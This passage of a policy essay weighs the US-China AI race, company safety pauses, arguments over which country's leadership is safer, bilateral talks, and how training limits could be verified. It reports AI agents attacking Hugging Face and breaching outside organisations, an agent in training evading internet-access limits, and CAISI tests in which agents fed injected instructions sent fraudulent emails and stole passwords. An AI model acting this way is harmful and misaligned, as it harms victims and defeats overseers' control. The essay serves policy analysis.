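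### Amodei's argument for a wider lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons why developers should slow down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of agents could do without instructions. Amodei worries that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

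Amodei proposes that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that others can check whether companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not want companies to stop training models.

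The lead limits the second step, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a lead of six and a half months would give American developers that much extra time for safety work, whether they stopped completely or worked at half speed for longer. That is about half the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible.

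*2028* (2026), a policy paper his company, Anthropic, published in May, argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough for the extra year or two if American developers were willing to use up the whole lead. The paper also warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts something similar. The measures the paper proposes would also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

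### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The limit is less strict if Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding close behind another to avoid the wind. The companies distil American models, copy proven efficiency methods, and buy training data a few months after American companies do, at much lower prices. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

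ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag of six to seven months would be 13 to 14 months without this help. The estimate is based partly on work by the think tank IFP, which calculated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, though there is little evidence for this.

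If American progress fell to half speed and Chinese progress fell to three-quarters, the gap would close by a quarter of a month every month. China would need 26 months to erase a lead of six and a half months. American developers would gain 13 months for safety work in that time, twice what they would gain if Chinese progress stayed at full speed. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, because nobody has observed a long American slowdown.

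How the United States slows down also matters. If American companies kept new models to themselves for another six months, Chinese developers would have no fresh models to distil during that time, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. But the most dangerous work would continue inside the companies. Limits on compute or on automated AI research would slow that work, but they would also shrink the American lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably keep some of its lead under such limits, and that it could therefore regulate AI without an agreement with China.

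Blocking distillation would widen the lead, but Chinese developers would then learn less from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Amodei's two aims, a longer lead and a slower pace, would therefore depend more on limiting China's supply of chips.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. In the model, this outcome disappears when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it gets fewer chips. Convincing Chinese developers that an uncontrolled system would hurt them too might therefore gain more time than another round of export controls.

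### How large a lead is enough?

Qian doubts that the United States would slow down even with a longer lead. Some people in Washington couldn't tell her how large a lead would be enough, but still wanted stricter export controls to widen it. She concludes from American policy that "enough" implicitly always means a larger lead than the present one. If she is right, the United States will never consider its lead large enough to slow down, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

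Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is only a partial answer, because the company presents it as a lead that the United States could achieve, not as the point at which American developers should start to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities they need to lead in, by how much and for how long. A lead in hacking might matter more for national security than a lead in writing essays, and an average over many benchmarks could hide which kind of lead a country has.

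President Trump's response to Amodei supports Qian. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and must not slow down, because "whoever wins AI wins". In the race models, a belief like this raises e, since it makes a rival's victory look close to a disaster. Leaders who hold it need a much longer lead before they feel safe, and they may never think their lead is long enough.

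Qian also argues that the feeling of being chased comes less from benchmarks than from other claims about China's strengths, such as its electricity and engineers. A longer measured lead would not remove that feeling. The missile race gives some support to this view, because the American build-up began with a large overestimate of Soviet strength.

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone committed in advance to a specific lead at which they would take more care. For example, a government could announce that it would require an extra three months of testing once Chinese models were 12 months behind. If the gap reached 12 months, the government's decision to keep or break that commitment would show whether too short a lead had been the real obstacle to more testing.

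### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in the summer and autumn. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company held its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

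After its models breached three outside organisations, Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

The incidents explain the pauses much better than the length of the lead does. They gave the companies specific faults to fix, and continuing without a fix might have led to another attack, a lawsuit or new regulation. A long lead doesn't explain the timing, because OpenAI's first pause came soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which cut the measured Chinese lag to between four and five months, the shortest of the year.

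The pauses were also small compared with the national lead. Two weeks was about a tenth of that lead at the time, and the pauses covered only some of each company's work. They show that a company can stop briefly under competitive pressure, but not that it would give up six months.

In February, by contrast, Anthropic had revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The best Chinese model then was Kimi K2.5, which was almost six months behind when it came out in January, so Anthropic made this change when China was further behind than it would be in July.

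The AI Safety Index reviewers found retreats similar to Anthropic's at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and called them "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

A few events in one year can't establish a general rule, but these fit poorly with the idea that a long national lead makes companies careful. They are easier to explain if American companies worry most about each other. Anthropic's condition does not require the competitor to be Chinese.

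### Rivalry at home

On Epoch AI's index, the median time a model has held the top score is seven weeks. Chinese models lag by six and a half months, or about 28 weeks, which is four times as long. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top, and a rival that takes first place may have been only a day behind. Still, if an American developer delayed its best model by two months, another American model would often pass it, while Chinese models would still be months behind.

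In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its closest competitor. If rivals differ in enmity, the one with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity (Δ/e) limits the leader's safety. If the leader is seven weeks ahead of an American rival and 28 weeks ahead of a Chinese one, the American rival sets this limit unless the Chinese rival's enmity is more than four times as high. Enmity has a maximum of 1, so the Chinese rival's can't be that high if the American rival's is above 0.25.

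OpenAI might well pass that threshold, since second place could cost it customers, staff and investors. But a government that considered a Chinese victory almost as bad as a disaster could still push companies to hurry, even if the companies worried more about each other. The calculation is only some evidence that domestic rivalry matters more than rivalry with China.

Some critics of Amodei make a similar point without the mathematics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. He calls a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leading company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry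 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

Amodei defends Anthropic's own position by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. For example, when job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety measure, the rivals take more interest in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that this is a bad trade-off. He thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, so encouraging others to copy them does not make up for encouraging them to race. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this would work to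 some extent.

A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while its rivals share the benefits. An agreement among all the American developers would avoid this, but competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on how fast to develop their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In November he called for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may speed up its own development, and control the pace of the most capable systems.

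Such a law would affect the race in roughly the same way as merging teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. In their example with µ = 2, maximum enmity, and teams that know each other's capabilities, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. If American developers slowed down together, none would lose its place to another, and the lead over China would become the main limit on how much time they could take. Tighter export controls can't do this by themselves, because they leave OpenAI and Anthropic as close to each other as before.

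## Would safety be better under American, Chinese or shared leadership?

American leadership probably protects better against governments abusing advanced AI. There is much less evidence that it protects better against AI that nobody controls, because that danger depends more on how fast and how carefully developers work than on where they work. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could reduce both dangers, but the talks that began in September 2026 have so far produced only general promises.

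### Losing control and abusing power

If an AI system escapes its operators' control, it matters little which country they come from. Misuse of power is a different danger, in which the system does what its operators want and they use it to dominate other people. For example, a government could have AI read every citizen's messages to find likely protesters, or a president could use it to stay in office after losing an election. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of losing control but makes such misuse easier.

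Let p be the chance that the leading country loses control of its AI, and q the chance that it abuses its power if it keeps control. The chance that one or the other happens is

p + (1 − p) × q

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 5% for the United States and 30% for China:

| Chance of losing control (p) | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37% |
| 60% | 62% | 72% |

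The choice of leader changes the total by more than 22 points in the top row but only ten in the bottom row, because a country that has lost control of its AI can't abuse the power it would have gained from it. People who think loss of control is likely therefore tend to care less about who leads. The formula also limits how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead. If hurrying raised the American p from 10% to 35%, the American total would be about 38%, slightly worse than the total for an unhurried Chinese lead.

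### The case for democratic leadership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for instance, the leaders of a Soviet coup wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the forces did not, and the coup collapsed within days. Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could remove this limit. Robots could replace the police, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty, so a regime might never fall.

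In a democracy, courts can overrule the government, journalists can expose it and voters can remove it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead largely for this reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he worries most about abuse by the Chinese Communist Party, but also about abuse by democratic governments and AI companies. Elections would not help much once a small group had seized power, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how that could happen even in a democracy, for example if the military relied on AI systems that were loyal to one person.

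Democratic checks also matter for loss of control, though less directly. Hearings and open criticism can expose a careless developer. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Congress publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). But democratic government doesn't guarantee caution, since voters also elected a president who opposes most limits on AI.

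### The case that the race is the danger

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The winner might also lose control of a system built in a hurry. Even if it kept control, giving a few people that much power could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

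Katzke and Futerman think the two governments face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if it knew the other would too. The payoffs below are invented, with higher numbers better for the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, holding back is worth 4r and racing is worth 3r + (1 − r). Holding back is better once r exceeds 50%. At 80%, for example, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.6. Inspections can help by raising r.

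The argument depends on winning the race alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no amount of trust would help. Aschenbrenner and Katzke agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but disagree about whether a country that won it in a race could use it safely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence the Chinese government is pushing for superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. Chinese policy does emphasise using AI in factories and services, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence.

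### The case for Chinese leadership

Few people argue openly that the world would be safer if China led alone. The Chinese government officially says that no country should shut others out. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive blocs and calls for AI to remain under human control. Anews reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained in December of a "technological iron curtain". China's opposition to exclusion is in some tension with its plan to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030.

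People who argue that Chinese leadership would be no worse for safety, or even better, usually point to the state's ability to stop a company quickly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, expected to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. A government that can do this could also stop a dangerous training run. Chinese policy documents name loss of control as a risk, so officials would have a stated reason to act.

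But Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators ten days before they stopped the sale. Officials who can halt a company for being dangerous can also do so because it has annoyed them, and the public can't easily tell which reason they acted on.

The main arguments bear on the two dangers to different degrees:

| Argument | Loss of control | Misuse of power |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, the press and voters can check developers and leaders | Some relevance | Strong, for American leadership |
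| AI could make a one-party state permanent | Almost none | Strong, against Chinese leadership |
| Racing makes developers less careful | Strong, against any race | Some, since governments take extra powers in a crisis |
| Beijing can stop a project quickly | Some, for Chinese leadership, if officials spot the danger | Counts against Chinese leadership |

### What Chinese models say about the Communist Party

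The clearest evidence of political control comes from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It asked models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line and measured how many of the party's talking points they agreed with. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

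In a separate test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. These results are not comparable with Kimi's percentages because CAISI later added questions to its test.

The difference between languages suggests that censorship mainly affects people who read Chinese, as one would expect if it is meant to protect the party at home. This supports the fear that Beijing would use more powerful AI in the same way, but it provides little evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

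Another result from the DeepSeek test is more relevant to control, because it concerns whether outsiders can take over an AI agent from its operator. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and slipped in malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the American frontier models, and in the simulation some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords. However, these were 2025 models, and the weakness may reflect how much security work DeepSeek had done rather than anything about China's political system.

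The US government had an interest in these results. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI also tested only for Chinese narratives, so it could not have detected a bias towards American government narratives. Washington has also tried to influence what models say, through a July 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, while China's content rules apply to the chatbots its citizens use. Censorship is also less of a concern for downloaded models, since they can be trained further. Sakana AI removed almost all of one model's political refusals this way.

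### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that year it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping limits on Claude's use in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

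A company could therefore refuse the military in public, explain its reasons and get a hearing in court. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to do the same, particularly as China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. But the American government could still punish a company for insisting on limits, and it quickly found another supplier. The dispute is good evidence that the United States has more checks on misuse of power than China, but it also gives reason to doubt that those checks would hold under wartime pressure.

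### Would either government slow down?

Neither government has offered to slow the development of its most capable AI. VOA reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed and would not permit "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Each had taken much the same position in Washington in September.

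Xi's statements sound more cautious, but he gives up little by making them. The country that is behind loses least from a general slowdown, and would gain if the leading country alone slowed down. A better test of Beijing's caution would be whether it delayed a Chinese model for safety reasons when that model was about to take the lead.

The American lead in AI may have made safety talks with China easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump has more freedom to approve them because he is confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A lead could therefore help diplomacy even if the leading country doesn't slow down. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

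### What the talks have produced

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither military is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. It included no inspections and did not cover conventional weapons or AI that only advises a commander.

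Under Trump, AI became part of US-China trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue at a round of trade talks in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Including AI in trade talks means that officials with real authority discuss it, but also makes it easier for either side to withhold cooperation on safety during a tariff dispute.

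After the Washington summit a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" for AI.

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would say the same, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' logs, which the company might not want to hand over.

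The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives a view from people on the Chinese side of the negotiations. It calls for a shared definition of serious risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and consequences for a side that fails to report.

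Military hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*. Defence officials held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026.

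The main announcement from Shenzhen concerned military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that no major military operation should start without a human. Under that version, an officer could launch an operation and leave AI to choose the targets. The difference matters because VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

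The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). That would do more to prevent incidents than a hotline, which only helps once something has gone wrong.

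Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, they endorsed several red lines. Among other things, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. The red lines aren't binding, but they give negotiators a list that Chinese and Western experts already accept.

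### What inspectors would have to check

Some promises are much easier to verify than others:

| Promise | What inspectors would need | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Chip counts, power use and training records | Hide chips or split the work between sites |
| Safety tests before use | The test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Submit a weaker version |
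| Limits on AI that does AI research | Records of what agents do inside companies | Describe the work as ordinary programming |
| Humans in military decisions | Access to secret weapons software | Change the software after the inspection |

A limit on training is the most practical because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit worked out a way to check such a limit in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

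1. Each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint changes if the model changes, but doesn't reveal the model's parameters.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the record. They can rerun short stretches of the training to make sure that the record is genuine.
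4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that a developer cannot simply leave some out.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer used a fraction f of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors checked n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips violated the rules, checking 300 at random would catch the developer about 95% of the time, even at a site with 100,000 chips.

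This works only for chips that inspectors know about. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top eight-bit speed could do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about five months. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, the site would use about 21 megawatts, so it would be easy to mistake for an ordinary industrial site. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 such sites. According to Anews, Huang told Congress in December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled.

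A run ten times as large would take the hidden site four years. Verification is therefore more realistic for the largest runs, but a limit set that high would miss a lot. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed only about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Limits on training also wouldn't stop a company from running too many agents with too little supervision.

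China is moving to its own chips. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As this shift continues, American companies' sales records will become less and less useful for tracking China's chips. But only a few factories in China can make the domestic chips, so inspectors at those factories could count most of the output if Beijing let them in.

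Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining security features inside chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a country would have to defeat several methods at once. Whistleblowers would probably be more useful in the United States, where an employee could expose a secret project to the press or Congress.

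### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that doesn't require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. Since each country would know this, none would try.

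A rival could sabotage a project because it feared Chinese or American domination, or because it thought the system was about to escape. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance on which actions would provoke sabotage, and to build large data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress has no obvious point at which a normal project becomes a bid for domination. If AI gradually takes over a company's research, a rival might wait too long or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also fail, because a company can keep copies of its model in several places. Katzke and Futerman treat the possibility of an attack by a rival as a reason not to race at all. Deterrence still needs verification, because it would be more stable if each side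 could inspect what the other was doing.

### What Japan and other middle powers could add

Countries that will not lead in AI can still influence an agreement through the chip supply. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together require every buyer of their machines, memory and materials to report how many AI chips it made and where they went. The United States would have to accept the same reporting, which could make it easier for Beijing to agree.

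The Netherlands has begun to act independently. El Balad reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI, a role for the United Nations and continued talks on export controls. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chip-making equipment to China, and said such decisions belonged to his own country. Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University called the statement's inclusion of military AI a very positive sign.

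Middle powers could also supply people and equipment that both sides might trust. Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and could host inspectors or a shared testing centre. Japan is less likely to seem neutral to Beijing because it is an American ally and has restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment. It could still help design monitoring devices that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled, and its AI Safety Institute could check whether a tested model matched the one in use. Both tasks would require access that American and Chinese developers are not currently required to give.
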